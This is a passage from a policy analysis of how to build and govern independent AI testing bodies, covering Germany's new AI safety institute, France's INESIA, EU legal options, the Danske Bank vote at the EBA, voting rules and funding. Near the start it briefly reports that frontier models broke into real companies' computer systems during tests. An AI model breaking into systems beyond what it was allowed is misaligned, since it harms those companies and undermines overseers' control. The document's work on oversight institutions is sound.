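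BSI covers security, which means protecting an AI system and its data from attack and misuse. BNetzA covers safety, which means preventing unintended faults, such as a self-driving car noticing an obstacle too late or a medical system missing a tumour on an X-ray.

The division works less well for the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently admitted that their models broke into real companies' computer systems during tests. BSI handles break-ins, but a model doing something its testers never intended looks like an unintended fault, which BNetzA handles. Unless someone decides which authority leads on such a case, the ministries may get two conflicting reports. In practice the authorities may not keep strictly to this division. *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), invest-in.berlin's summary of the government's information, describes them examining leading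 models together for cyber risks and, increasingly, for loss of control.

The institute has no regulatory mandate, and the government calls it a "think and do tank". But its two parent bodies, BNetzA and BSI, are regulators. Germany published its law implementing the EU's AI Act in the federal gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) on 28 July, and BNetzA is now the central authority for enforcing the Act in Germany. BSI has its own enforcement powers over information security.

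Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, explain why this could put developers off. A company that voluntarily showed the institute an unreleased model might worry that BNetzA would use what it learned to ask the Commission to act against the company under the AI Act. They suggest that the institute pass BSI and BNetzA only general findings about risks, without confidential details about a particular developer. That would be easier if the institute were not currently made up of BSI and BNetzA staff.

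Wählisch worries about the opposite failure, in which the institute does impressive research that changes nothing because no official has to act on its findings. He wants the government to decide in advance which authority can demand a correction, and when BSI, BNetzA or the EU's AI Office must become involved.

A narrow rule could probably address most of both concerns. The institute would keep ordinary results confidential but would have to notify a named regulator if a model crossed a written danger threshold, which developers would know before granting access. Some developers would still refuse, but accommodating them would mean keeping serious dangers from the authorities, and a government has little reason to pay for a tester that does that.

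### The case for a state-owned company

Legally, the institute is still a joint project of federal authorities, so a developer that signed an agreement with it today would presumably be dealing with the Federal Republic. The main proposal for its permanent form is a limited liability company (GmbH) owned by the federal government. The think tank KIRA recommended this to the government in March 2025, according to the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026). *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, makes the same recommendation, and Pralle and colleagues also favour a GmbH.

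The argument is mostly about pay. The *Besserstellungsverbot* (ban on better treatment) in German budget rules stops bodies that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has promised world-class experts, who can earn far more at an AI developer.

Supporters of a GmbH point to SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk inventions, which is a GmbH. Section 5 of its 2023 act lets the company itself decide to pay above the usual level where there are compelling reasons. Lawmakers reasoned that an employer in a very competitive field has to negotiate quickly and make binding offers. The act also gives SPRIND some freedom to carry money over from one year to the next.

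The company form matters less than the comparison suggests. Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that the freedoms come from the legislation, not from the form itself. SPRIND was already a GmbH in 2019, four years before it got its act. Bitkom likewise proposes that the cabinet first decide to found the company, and that a law then exempt it from the pay rule and later open the way to classified material. If the law stalls, the company will still have to pay its staff as a ministry does.

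Britain's AI Security Institute offers more competitive salaries than the rest of the civil service, even though it is part of a government department and not a company. It has over 250 staff, according to Bitkom. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether German public law could allow something similar. If it could, the main argument for a GmbH, that it can offer competitive pay, would mostly disappear.

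A GmbH would change who formally controls the institute, but would not obviously make it more independent. The federal government would be the sole shareholder, would appoint the managing director and could issue instructions. Pralle and colleagues see these rights as an advantage because they keep the institute democratically accountable. The same rights could also weaken its independence, since a minister could use them to delay an awkward report.

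Control is also hard to share in such a company. BSI and BNetzA are parts of the federal administration without legal personality, so they cannot hold shares. The institute would legally have one owner, and one ministry would normally cast its vote. Bitkom asks for a single lead ministry, preferably the digital ministry, so that the institute can decide quickly and spend less time on coordination. This makes sense for speed, but the interior ministry would then keep a say only if the articles or a statute gave it one, and the director would have nobody to turn to when the lead ministry objected to a finding.

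Bitkom's members include nearly all the large global technology companies, which have an interest in a tester with no regulatory powers. Its organisational advice may still be right, but that interest is a reason for some caution about the narrow mandate Bitkom proposes, which would exclude consumer protection, data protection, labour questions and AI ethics.

The German government has not chosen a legal form for its AI safety institute. In late October it had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). Berlin is the institute's seat for the first phase only. The state of Saarland, which wants the institute in Saarbrücken, has offered to help with the rent temporarily, which would give another government a stake in it.

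Franziska Weindauer, who heads the AI testing laboratory of the inspection organisation TÜV, has called for a quick decision on the structure (dts Nachrichtenagentur, *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle*, 2026). On 13 November parliament held its first debate on a motion from the opposition Greens to turn the institute into a capable and independent testing body, and then sent the motion to committee (Bundestag, *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, 2026).

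### France's institute without a legal entity

INESIA, France's counterpart, has kept the form that Germany is starting with. The French government launched it in early 2025 and chose not to create a new legal structure. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security steers it for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise does so for the economy ministry. Four existing public bodies do the work: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the digital research institute; LNE, the national testing and measurement laboratory; and PEReN, a government unit of data specialists that helps regulators examine digital platforms.

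France chose core institutions with less enforcement power than Germany's. ANSSI has some supervisory duties, but none of the four French institutions has BNetzA's central role in enforcing the AI Act, so developers have less reason to fear that a cooperative test will lead to an investigation.

France can also work around INESIA's lack of legal personality. Inria and LNE are public establishments that can sign contracts and employ people themselves, so either could in principle agree access to a model with a developer and work on it under INESIA's name. But the member that signed would then control who saw the model, and the other three would depend on it. Authorities planning to copy this arrangement should decide beforehand which of them will sign, and should get that member's written promise that the others can use the access too.

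INESIA could be closed as easily as it was created, because no statute protects it. Its members would survive and keep their skills, though, so closing it would do less damage than closing a company with its own staff.

### The EU consortium and the European Future AI Initiative

A single country can set up a testing body as a state-owned company, such as a GmbH, or by statute. Several EU countries can set up a shared body as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that EU lawmakers created in 2022 for digital projects involving at least three member states. The governments apply to the Commission, which creates the consortium by a formal decision. The consortium has legal personality in every member state and can own property, employ staff and go to court. Its member states vote in an assembly, and a director represents it. Unless its statutes provide otherwise, each member's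 liability is limited to its contribution. Existing consortia work on language technology, blockchain services and digital models of cities.

Seven countries now want to use a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) for AI research. On 2 December 2026 France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris, with the Commission's support. Libnanews reports that the states will pool public computing capacity in the EDIC, which will be the shareholder of a non-profit laboratory set up as a European company. The laboratory will recruit the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

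The initiative is a research laboratory and will not test models for regulators, but a shared testing body could borrow its two-tier design. Governments could argue in the upper organisation, the consortium, about how many computing hours each contributes, while a director in the lower one decided which models to test. To protect the director, the lower body's articles would have to forbid the consortium from giving instructions on individual tests. Otherwise the consortium would keep considerable influence as a shareholder, and the extra layer between ministers and testers would only make that influence harder to see.

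The governments still have to create both organisations and choose the laboratory's management, and they expect operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027. They are considering providing 100 million graphics-processor hours a year for five years, but have not published how much each will give or at which sites. Industrial partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. A testing body could not easily accept such support from companies with a stake in the models it judges, though a research laboratory can.

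An EDIC would suit a cross-border testing body reasonably well in one respect, because its staff and property would not belong to any single member state. One drawback is that the Commission, which regulates AI models through its AI Office, attends the assembly without a vote but can veto decisions about work funded by the EU's centrally managed programmes. Another is that an EDIC has no power to demand a model from a developer, so its members or the Commission would have to do that for it.

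### Shared testing support under Article 84

EU law contains a simpler option for national regulators who need a laboratory, one that requires no new organisation. *Article 84*, an entry in the European Commission's online guide to the AI Act, states that the Commission "shall designate one or more Union AI testing support structures". These will also give independent technical or scientific advice to the Commission, the board of national AI authorities, or market surveillance authorities (the national regulators that check products on sale).

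Article 84 refers to Article 21(6) of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, for the main tasks. Under that law the Commission may choose a member state's public laboratory, or one of its own, as a Union testing facility for a type of product such as toys or radio equipment. The facility tests products at the request of market surveillance authorities, their EU network or the Commission. It also advises the network and develops new methods of analysis. It may work only for public authorities, and the authorities may also use other laboratories.

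If Portugal's regulator suspected that a recruitment system gave lower scores to women returning from parental leave, it could ask the support structure to run the test, then use the result in its own case against the supplier. Portugal would not need its own AI laboratory, and no regulator would have to give up a power. The regulators would share the running of tests and some of the method, but each would still choose which products to test and which remedy to apply.

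The same features limit its independence. A support structure tests on request, so it cannot decide by itself to examine a model that every regulator would prefer to leave alone. Article 84 gives it no right to publish or to demand a model. The Commission chooses the structure and also enforces the rules on general-purpose models. This arrangement may suit four regulators that only need competent testing, but it will not suit a founder who wants a body that can embarrass its founders.

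The Commission's entry for Article 84 lists no designation, and the article sets no deadline for one. If a national institute took on the role, it would test at regulators' request and for their cases, and German industry wants AISI Deutschland to avoid that link with regulators.

### What EU courts let a body decide

A shared body that could issue binding verdicts would need a law, and EU law limits how much discretion its founders can give it. The limits go back to a 1958 ruling by the Court of Justice. Earlier that decade, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a fund that evened out scrap metal prices, and steelmakers had to pay levies into it. The Italian steelmaker Meroni refused to pay and took the case to the Court, which ruled in its favour.

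The judges set conditions that EU lawyers still call the Meroni doctrine. An authority cannot delegate a power it does not have. It must transfer powers expressly, and the body receiving them must meet the duties the authority would have had, such as giving reasons and accepting review by the courts. The authority may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court can check against objective criteria. It may not delegate discretion wide enough to let the body make economic policy, because that would shift responsibility away from those to whom the treaty gave it.

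In case C-270/12, Britain, then an EU member, relied on Meroni to challenge a power that a 2012 EU regulation gave the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). ESMA could restrict short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back more cheaply, but only if there was a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national regulators had not dealt with adequately. Britain argued that judging such a threat is highly subjective and has large economic consequences, so lawmakers could not leave it to an agency.

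In January 2014 the Court rejected the challenge. It pointed out that EU lawmakers had created ESMA as a public body, unlike the private-law bodies in Meroni, and that the EU courts could review ESMA's decisions. The regulation also restricted ESMA closely, requiring it to weigh listed factors, consult the European Systemic Risk Board, notify the national regulators concerned, and review any restriction at least every three months.

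The Court reasoned similarly in a 2021 case about BNetzA's work as an energy regulator. Germany argued that regulators who took no instructions from ministers would lack democratic legitimacy. The Court accepted such regulators because EU legislation defined their task closely and left them to make technical assessments, not free political choices. So EU law does not require a minister to approve an expert body's decisions, as long as lawmakers have defined its task closely enough.

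Both judgments bear on a testing body's verdicts. Reporting that a model helped with 12 of 200 phishing requests is a finding of fact and raises little difficulty under Meroni. If legislation set a maximum failure rate of 5% for a test, a body that declared a model non-compliant would be applying a rule, and judges could check how it had done so. A power to ban models that pose "unacceptable risks to society" would be legally much riskier, because the body would have to decide how much fraud a country should tolerate in exchange for a useful assistant.

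The middle case is difficult because AI test scores depend on choices that look technical. In the 2024 pilot's reading test, a model could pass or fail depending on how long the testers worked on their instructions. Lawmakers who want the verdict to survive a court challenge should therefore set a pass mark, a published method, a minimum testing effort, and a rule for scoring answers that partly refuse and partly help.

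Lawmakers could also copy ESMA's power to impose temporary restrictions. After consulting the national regulators, the body might issue a warning or suspension when a model crossed a defined threshold. The measure would lapse after three months unless the body renewed it. A more cautious option is to follow medicines regulation, in which experts at the European Medicines Agency assess a new medicine and the Commission takes the binding decision on whether to allow its sale. The experts control their scientific opinion, and a politically accountable body is responsible for the decision. This is probably the safer design for an AI tester, provided that the tester can publish its opinion before the regulator decides.

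Meroni applies to powers under EU law, while a purely national body would face the limits of its own country's constitution. Outside the EU, the hardest part may be getting one country's parliament to let a body in another country make any decisions.

### Food standards and medicines in Australia and New Zealand

Australia and New Zealand have twice tried to set up a shared regulator, using similar legal tools each time. The food regulator still operates, but they abandoned the medicines regulator before it opened.

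Australia and New Zealand started with food, signing a treaty on joint food standards in 1995. New Zealand joined a system that Australia's federal, state and territory governments already shared. The standards body, now called Food Standards Australia New Zealand, is an agency under an Australian statute, with legal personality and a board that includes New Zealanders. It writes standards on matters such as additives, ingredients and labels. A council of food ministers can ask it to review a standard, and can amend or reject the result. Each country then applies the standard through its own law and enforces it with its own inspectors.

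New Zealand has one vote in ten on that council, so the others can easily outvote it. It accepts this partly because the treaty lets it depart from a joint standard in exceptional cases, for reasons such as health, trade or culture. Some parts of the code, such as food hygiene rules, have applied only to Australia from the start. Ministers agreed that bakers must use flour with added folic acid, which prevents some birth defects, and Australia began requiring it in 2009. New Zealand's government postponed the rule for its own bakers, later made fortification voluntary, and then made it mandatory under its own law in 2023. The joint body kept operating throughout those fourteen years of open disagreement.

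The medicines project was far more ambitious. Under a treaty signed in 2003, a single agency would have replaced Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration and New Zealand's Medsafe. It would have licensed individual medicines and medical devices for both markets, monitored them afterwards and enforced the rules. Australian law would have created the agency, and New Zealand's parliament would have had to pass a law giving it power there.

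New Zealand's Parliament never passed the bill needed to carry out the treaty with Australia. The treaty also covered herbal remedies and dietary supplements, which New Zealand regulated lightly, and makers and users of these products objected to needing licences from a joint agency. Opposition parties argued that New Zealand would lose control to Australia. In July 2007 the minority government conceded that it lacked the votes and shelved the bill. The two prime ministers revived the plan in 2011, but the health ministers abandoned it in November 2014 after a review of progress and of the costs and benefits to each country.

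The most convincing explanation for the difference is how much power each treaty transferred. The food body writes rules, which ministers can send back and New Zealand can decline. The medicines agency would have decided whether a named company could sell a named product in Auckland, with no national regulator to fall back on. All of its powers also depended on a single contested vote, so opponents of supplement licensing could stop the sharing of hospital drug assessments, which had much less to do with their complaint.

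Other causes were also at work, and two cases are too few to separate their effects. New Zealand joined a food system that was already running, whereas the medicines agency would have required dismantling two working regulators, with costs long before any savings. New Zealand's government in 2007 also had no majority of its own, and one with a majority might have passed the same bill. But the lack of a majority would not explain why the two governments stopped in 2014, after weighing the costs and benefits.

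Following the food model, the founders of an AI testing body could start by jointly adopting a test method, which each would put into force under its own law. Verdicts on named models are closer to medicine licences. Founders who want to share these verdicts would do better to transfer power over one category at a time, such as cybersecurity tests of the most capable models, and leave contested matters like privacy or medical advice for a later vote. An opt-out would help keep a reluctant founder in, but it should cover only what that founder does with a result. If it also let the founder stop the test or suppress the report, the other members would lose the evidence too.

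## Giving the body its own decisions

A testing body is autonomous only if its staff can decide five matters without a founder's consent: which models to test, the method, the finding, when to publish it, and whom to hire. Legal personality does not guarantee this autonomy, because the founders can still sit on the board that approves every report.

Founders would still set the body's purpose and budget and choose the kinds of harm it studies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar division of roles for the licensed private testers that some US states are introducing. These testers would apply criteria set by lawmakers rather than decide for themselves which risks deserve regulation.

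### Protecting the five decisions

Statutes for independent bodies often begin with a ban on instructions. Board members of the European Banking Authority (EBA), for example, may not seek or take instructions from any government, and governments may not try to influence them. Such a ban gives a director a lawful reason to refuse an order, but it is weaker against informal pressure, such as a friendly call from a founding government suggesting a later publication date. A duty to keep a record of every such approach for auditors would discourage most of them.

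The rule that founders may add models to the test list but not remove them protects the choice of models, but founders can get around it by filling the list. If a body can test thirty models a year and five founders each add six, the director has no time left to test a model that none of them wants examined. The statute could reserve a third of the testing time for models the director chooses.

The director should adopt the testing method after consulting the founders, and publish it before testing starts so that nobody can adjust it once results come in. A founder can still narrow what is tested without changing the method, for example by asking for tests only in English or only with the developer's safety filter switched on. Kalkar and colleagues want each verification record to list what the evaluators left out and how that limits the conclusion. A shared body could also record who asked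 for each omission.

The evaluator who led the test should sign the finding, and no board should vote on it. Founders could have ten working days to point out factual errors, and the body would publish their comments with the report. The evaluator's signature has to cover the summary too, because the usual way around these rules is to soften the wording there, and a minister may read only that page. For example, "The model helped with 12 of 200 phishing requests" becomes "the model was robust in most cases".

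A deadline is the best protection for publication. Each report could go online sixty days after the last test run unless the director, not a founder, postpones it for a fixed period and gives a written reason. If the sixty days began when the report was final, a founder could delay publication by repeatedly asking for another draft.

Founders can also delay a report by calling it secret. Some details do need protection, but *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that officials may classify the content of AI developers' decision records but never the fact that the records exist. The same principle would work here. The public would at least learn that the body had tested the model and why it was withholding the result.

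Founders can do the most damage to the body's independence through appointments, without interfering with any tests. A director who serves one fixed term of perhaps six years doesn't have to worry about reappointment. If only a court can remove the director, and only for serious misconduct or incapacity, founders cannot dismiss a director over a report they dislike. The director should appoint everyone else at the body.

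But founders can leave posts empty. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in World Trade Organization disputes, and by December 2019 it had too few members to hear a case. A clause that keeps the outgoing director in office until a successor starts would prevent a vacancy in that post.

Junior staff need protection as well. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's production lines, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the line and nobody may punish them for it.

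### The Danske Bank vote

The European Banking Authority (EBA) is an example of a body whose founders kept control of its findings. This EU agency checks whether national authorities supervise banks properly, but its Board of Supervisors consists of senior officials from those same authorities, which also provide most of its budget.

Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion of suspicious money flowed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, a Danish bank. In September 2018 the European Commission asked the EBA to investigate whether the Danish and Estonian supervisors had broken EU law by failing to stop it.

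Under the procedure of the European Banking Authority (EBA), staff investigate, and a panel of the chair and six board members from uninvolved countries decides whether to propose a finding. The whole board then votes on the proposal by simple majority. According to the EBA's *Final minutes* (2019) for February, a call for panel members drew no interest, and the agency had to look for another way to fill the panel.

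The staff identified four breaches of EU banking and anti-money-laundering law, and the panel sent the board a draft recommendation. The board discussed it in Paris on 16 April 2019. According to the European Banking Authority's *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019), the Danish and Estonian members spoke first and argued that the facts did not support the conclusions.

Other members worried that the draft applied current standards to old events and relied too heavily on information from a country outside the EU. Some suggested a peer review instead. Some conceded that, with hindsight, the supervision had failed, but said that other supervisors whose banks had gone wrong could face similar criticism. One member spoke in favour of the draft, but the board rejected it.

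The EBA did not release the record of how each country had voted until October 2021, two and a half years after the vote and after the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, had criticised its refusal to do so. MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021) reported that only France had supported the draft. Thirteen countries had voted against it, including Denmark and Estonia. Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA’s Proposal* (2021) counted twelve abstentions, among them Germany, Ireland and the UK, which leaves two of the 28 members who did not vote.

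These numbers mean that at least five of the six ordinary panel members did not vote for their own panel's draft. They may have found the Danish and Estonian replies convincing, but the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, found written evidence of attempts to lobby panel members while they were deliberating. The EBA had no specific rules on whether panel members could accept such approaches. In their 2021 report, the auditors called national supervisors "too dominant" in the EBA's governance.

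The lost vote also affected later cases. The Commission had asked the EBA to look into two other money-laundering matters. The EBA declined both, after 13 and 26 months, because of the decision in an earlier case. The auditors concluded that the EBA had become reluctant to investigate.

By one count, the European Banking Authority (EBA) has found a breach of EU law in a single money laundering case since it gained the power to do so in 2010. Its board made that finding in 2018 against a Maltese authority over Pilatus Bank, although Malta's board member took part in the vote. So a board made up of a body's founders can find against one of them.

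### What the reforms changed

Since January 2020, EU law has required board members with a conflict of interest to stay out of the discussion and the vote. Under the EBA's policy, anyone from the same country as the accused authority has a conflict. The EBA had argued that it could not exclude the Danish and Estonian members under its earlier rules, because the Commission had advised that no member should ever lose the vote.

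In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Banking Authority’s refusal to grant public access*, Emily O'Reilly noted that the EBA's 2011 rules already stopped members with a "material conflict" from voting. She found it hard to see why an institutional conflict should be treated differently.

The new rule would not have changed the Danske result, since without the Danish and Estonian votes the draft would still have lost by eleven to one. The rule could change the result of a closer vote. If all twelve abstainers had joined France, the count would have been 13 to 13, and excluding the two accused authorities would have given the draft a majority of 13 to 11.

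A different default might have mattered more. If a panel's draft had stood unless a majority of all 28 members voted against it, opponents would have needed 15 votes, and they had 13. Members might have voted differently under such a rule, but abstaining would no longer have helped to block the draft. At the European Central Bank, the supervisory board's draft decisions already take effect unless the Governing Council objects within a period of at most ten working days.

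The auditors judged that the 2020 reform left the main weaknesses in place. Pervenche Berès, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the reform, had wanted an executive board with independent members, according to social-ecologie.eu's *Danske Bank the scandal proves the urgent need of independent authorities*. The final law did not include one.

### The case for letting founders decide

The Danish FSA (2019) saw nothing improper in the vote, because the law gives the decision to the board and a staff draft that the board rejected does not establish a breach. Its director general, Jesper Berg, told MLex that countries take part in all decisions in most EU forums, including decisions that closely concern them.

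The draft also faced a serious legal objection. The European Banking Authority's interim chair wrote to the Commission in *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019) that many members did not think the duties in question were "clear and unconditional" enough to support a finding.

They may have been right about the law, but the vote is poor evidence that they were, because two of the judges were the accused, someone had lobbied the panel, and every other judge could imagine being accused next.

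A more general defence is that founders must answer for the results they act on. If a banking supervisor bans a chatbot because of a shared finding, the developer will sue the supervisor and parliament will question it. The supervisor can reasonably object to defending a conclusion it had no part in.

This is a good argument for giving founders control of the remedy and the right to see the evidence, comment on it and request a repeat test, but a weak one for letting them vote on findings such as whether a model helped with 12 requests or 20. Judges rely on forensic laboratories without voting on the results, and they can reject the evidence if they give reasons. Likewise, a founder who disagreed with a finding could publish a dissent, decline to act, and be held accountable for that choice.

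Founders have a better claim to vote on matters of judgment, such as the patient-privacy question from the third joint exercise, as long as they vote before testing begins, when nobody knows which model will fail.

If founders do vote on findings, they should vote in public. The EBA argued that publishing individual votes would expose members to pressure to follow national interests. O'Reilly replied that secrecy may make undue pressure more likely, because outsiders cannot examine how members voted, and she was particularly concerned about pressure from colleagues under investigation. Her argument is the stronger one for founders, who hold public office. Evaluators who raise doubts inside the body have more to lose, so the body could reasonably keep their names confidential.

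### How voting rules affect a finding

The damage a founders' vote can do depends partly on the voting rule. Suppose a body with five founders makes a sound finding that a model is unsafe, and each founder independently has a 90% chance of accepting it.

Under unanimity all five must accept, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the rule blocks about four sound findings in ten. A simple majority needs at least three acceptances. The probabilities of exactly five, four and three are 0.590, 0.328 and 0.073, which add up to 0.991, so this rule blocks fewer than one sound finding in a hundred.

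The assumption that founders decide independently is weak, since some may share a government or trade favours. Suppose instead that the five vote as a bloc half the time, with a 0.9 chance that they all accept, and otherwise decide separately. Each founder still accepts nine findings in ten, but the correlation between any two founders' votes is now 0.5.

| Votes needed | Founders decide independently | Correlation of 0.5 | Founders always vote alike |
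|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 75% | 90% |
| Four of five | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Three of five | 99% | 95% | 90% |

When the founders' votes are correlated, a unanimity rule blocks fewer findings because the refusals cluster on the same few. Under a simple majority, correlation raises the share of blocked findings from under 1% to over 5%. If the founders always vote alike, the voting rule makes no difference.

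Refusals will probably also be concentrated among the findings that matter most. Suppose nine findings in ten are routine, and each founder accepts them with probability 0.95. The tenth is awkward, perhaps because a minister has praised the model, and each founder accepts it with probability 0.45. The average is still 0.9, but a simple majority rule would then pass only 41% of the awkward findings, and a unanimity rule 2%. The majority rule would still pass 94% of all findings, which could easily reassure a reviewer who looked only at the total.

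Excluding a conflicted founder from a vote can make a small board less likely to accept a finding. Suppose one founder approved a model and would accept a finding about it with probability 0.2, while each of the other four would accept it with probability 0.9. If all five vote independently, a simple majority accepts the finding 95.7% of the time. If the conflicted founder is excluded and the finding still needs three votes from the remaining four, the figure falls to 94.8%. Excluding the founder helps only if a tie counts in favour of the finding, which raises the figure to 99.6%.

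### Founders, independent members or both

A board of founders has advantages. Its members know the products, can act on the results, and will probably pay more attention to a body they run themselves. But they also share an interest in not setting a precedent against one another, as some comments at the Danske meeting suggest.

Independent members don't have that interest, but the founders will usually appoint them. A board without any founders may also lose touch with the regulators who are supposed to use its findings. A regulator that feels shut out can ignore the reports or press for a smaller budget.

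Founders and independent members can share one board. If four independents join the five founders, a majority is five votes out of nine. If the independents always accept a sound finding, it needs only one founder's vote to pass. A sound but awkward finding, which each founder accepts with probability 0.45, would then pass 95% of the time, compared with 41% on a board of founders alone. This result depends heavily on who the independents are, and would fall to 68% if two of the four voted like founders.

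Alternatively, founders and independent members can sit on separate boards with separate jobs. MLex reported that concern about the EBA's independence had led the Commission to propose a new agency to supervise money-laundering checks at large financial institutions. EU lawmakers created the agency in 2024 as the Anti-Money Laundering Authority.

National supervisors sit on the authority's general board, which deals with common rules and guidance. An executive board, made up of the chair and five full-time independent members, decides on individual institutions. The national supervisors can give an opinion on a draft decision, and the executive board must explain in writing if it departs from that opinion. The authority does not start supervising institutions directly until 2028, so the arrangement has not yet been tested by a case like Danske Bank.

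Separate boards probably suit a testing body best, because founders can debate priorities on one board without seeing the draft findings that go to the other. Independent experts could advise the director on methods and hear founders' or developers' complaints about a test. In the EU, however, the founders' lawyers may object that the founders are giving up too much control.

### The joint-control test in EU procurement law

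Public authorities in the EU must normally invite competing offers before they pay someone else for a service above a certain value. For central government departments the threshold is about €140,000, so one €200,000 model test would exceed it. A regulator could therefore have to let commercial testing firms bid for the work it had set up a shared body to do.

Article 12 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) exempts work from its procurement rules when authorities give it to a body they control much as they control their own departments. Several authorities can control such a body jointly, under three conditions.

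- Its decision-making bodies consist of representatives of all the participating authorities, though one person may represent several of them.
- The authorities can jointly exert decisive influence over its strategic objectives and significant decisions.
- It does not pursue interests contrary to theirs.

The body must also do more than 80% of its work on tasks that these authorities, or other bodies they control, give it. Private investors may not hold a direct stake in it, with narrow exceptions.

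The EU's Court of Justice applies the representation rule strictly. VBK's *When does cooperation between contracting authorities qualify as an exception* describes a Belgian case in which a public housing company bought one share in Igretec, a public project-management body, so it could hire Igretec without a tender. One of the housing company's directors sat on Igretec's board, but only as the representative of a municipality. The Court ruled that the housing company did not share control. A small regulator that joined a testing body cheaply, without its own seat or a delegate who formally represented it, would not share control either.

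Founders can make a testing body more independent by staying out of its decisions, but this also makes it easier for a commercial rival to argue that they no longer control it and should have held a tender.

### Transferring the task outright

Founders can avoid the control test by fully transferring the task to the shared body. In the leading case, the city and region of Hanover, in Germany, created a joint public association to handle waste at the end of 2002 and gave it their staff and equipment. Remondis, a private waste company, later argued that the association was doing so much work for other customers that the arrangement had become an unlawful contract.

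The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Arrêt de la Cour* (2016) that transferring a task to a new body is not a public contract if the transfer is genuine. The new body must receive both the responsibility for the task and the powers that go with it, and it must have decision-making and financial autonomy. A transfer is not genuine if the founders keep financial control of the task or must approve the body's decisions in advance.

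The Court accepted that founders can keep some influence over the body through an assembly, but they cannot use it to interfere in how the body carries out its task. In Hanover, the heads of the two administrations sat in an assembly that elected the association's manager, and they had to vote as their own authorities instructed. The transfer need not be permanent, and Mills & Reeve suggest that authorities could make it for a fixed term.

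EU procurement law thus accepts a body that its founders jointly control and one that they have made independent, but a body in between may qualify as neither. Suppose independent experts hold most of the seats on a testing body's only board, so the founders cannot exert decisive influence, but each founder must approve every report before publication. The founders could then have too little control to pass the joint-control test and too much to pass the Hanover test. Founders who disagree about independence could easily compromise on such a design.

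Bevan Brittan's *When a transfer of competences by a contracting authority is not subject* (2017) emphasises that the founders must completely relinquish the powers they transfer. A medicines regulator that transferred all AI testing could therefore no longer run even small checks at home. It would do better to transfer a narrow task, such as testing the models on a joint list, and keep its ordinary power to inspect products on the market.

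The ruling also rests on the EU's duty to respect how each member state organises itself, so it is much less certain to protect founders from several countries.

### Keeping control of the rules and not the results

Founders who rely on joint control can still protect the body's findings. Article 12 requires them to have decisive influence over "strategic objectives and significant decisions", and a single test on one model is hardly a strategic objective. A founders' council could therefore set the yearly priorities, adopt the budget, appoint the director and approve the general testing rules, while the director and evaluators decided each case.

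It is hard to say whether publishing a particular report counts as a significant decision, though it feels like one to the banking supervisor who approved the chatbot. The safest approach is for the founders to exercise their influence in advance, by jointly adopting the sixty-day publication rule, the grounds for delay and the method for scoring doubtful answers. The director would then apply those rules to whatever the tests found. The founders could change a rule by joint vote, but only for tests that had not yet begun.

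A report that embarrasses one founder does not breach the condition about contrary interests if the statutes define the founders' common interest as accurate and timely evidence about AI models. A court could still disagree, and a commercial testing firm that had lost the work would have a reason to sue.

The directive requires the testing body's "decision-making bodies" to include representatives of all the founders. If an advisory board of independent scientists had the final word on findings, a court might count it as one of those bodies, so it is safer for the board to advise and the director to decide. Giving the director real authority should not by itself defeat joint control, since ordinary publicly owned companies also have managers who run the daily work.

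Another exemption lets authorities cooperate under a contract, without any control test, if they pursue objectives that they all share, act only in the public interest, and perform less than 20% of the activities concerned on the open market. This could suit a joint exercise in which each institute contributes tasks, languages or evaluators. It would not cover a regulator that only pays the bill, because the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2020, in another case brought by Remondis, that an authority that merely reimburses another's costs is not cooperating.

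The European Union's directive also exempts service contracts between public authorities that are awarded because a published law gives the authority doing the work an exclusive right to do it. A parliament creating a testing agency by statute could include such a right, as long as it was compatible with the EU treaties. The regulators could then buy tests from the agency without sitting on its board.

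## Giving the body its own money

Founders who have no vote on a finding can still respond to it when they set the next budget. If a banking supervisor pays 40% of a testing body's costs and a report embarrasses the supervisor in March, it can offer half as much in September and blame general savings. Most safeguards against this are easy to adopt if the founders agree on them at the start, before any report has annoyed anyone.

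### Where the income comes from

| Source | Who can reduce it | When | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' yearly contributions | Any founder | Every year | Work the body could postpone |
| Multi-year grant | The government or founders that give it | At renewal, or sooner if nothing binds them | Salaries and computing |
| Levy on developers | The legislature, or the authority that sets the rate | Slowly | Salaries, computing and routine tests |
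| Fee per test | Whoever orders the tests | At once | Extra tests |
| Gifts in kind, such as computing credits | The donor | When the gift runs out | One-off research |

Yearly contributions are the easiest to start with, because no parliament has to pass a law. But they make the body's funding depend on every founder's yearly budget decisions. Founders can also earmark their contributions, so one that gives €5 million "for cybersecurity tests only" chooses part of the test list without a vote.

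A grant fixed for several years protects the body better, but only until the renewal year. A director whose five-year grant expires in December will be tempted to hold an awkward report until January. Founders can reduce that temptation by deciding on renewal in the third year, so that a refusal still leaves the body about two years of money.
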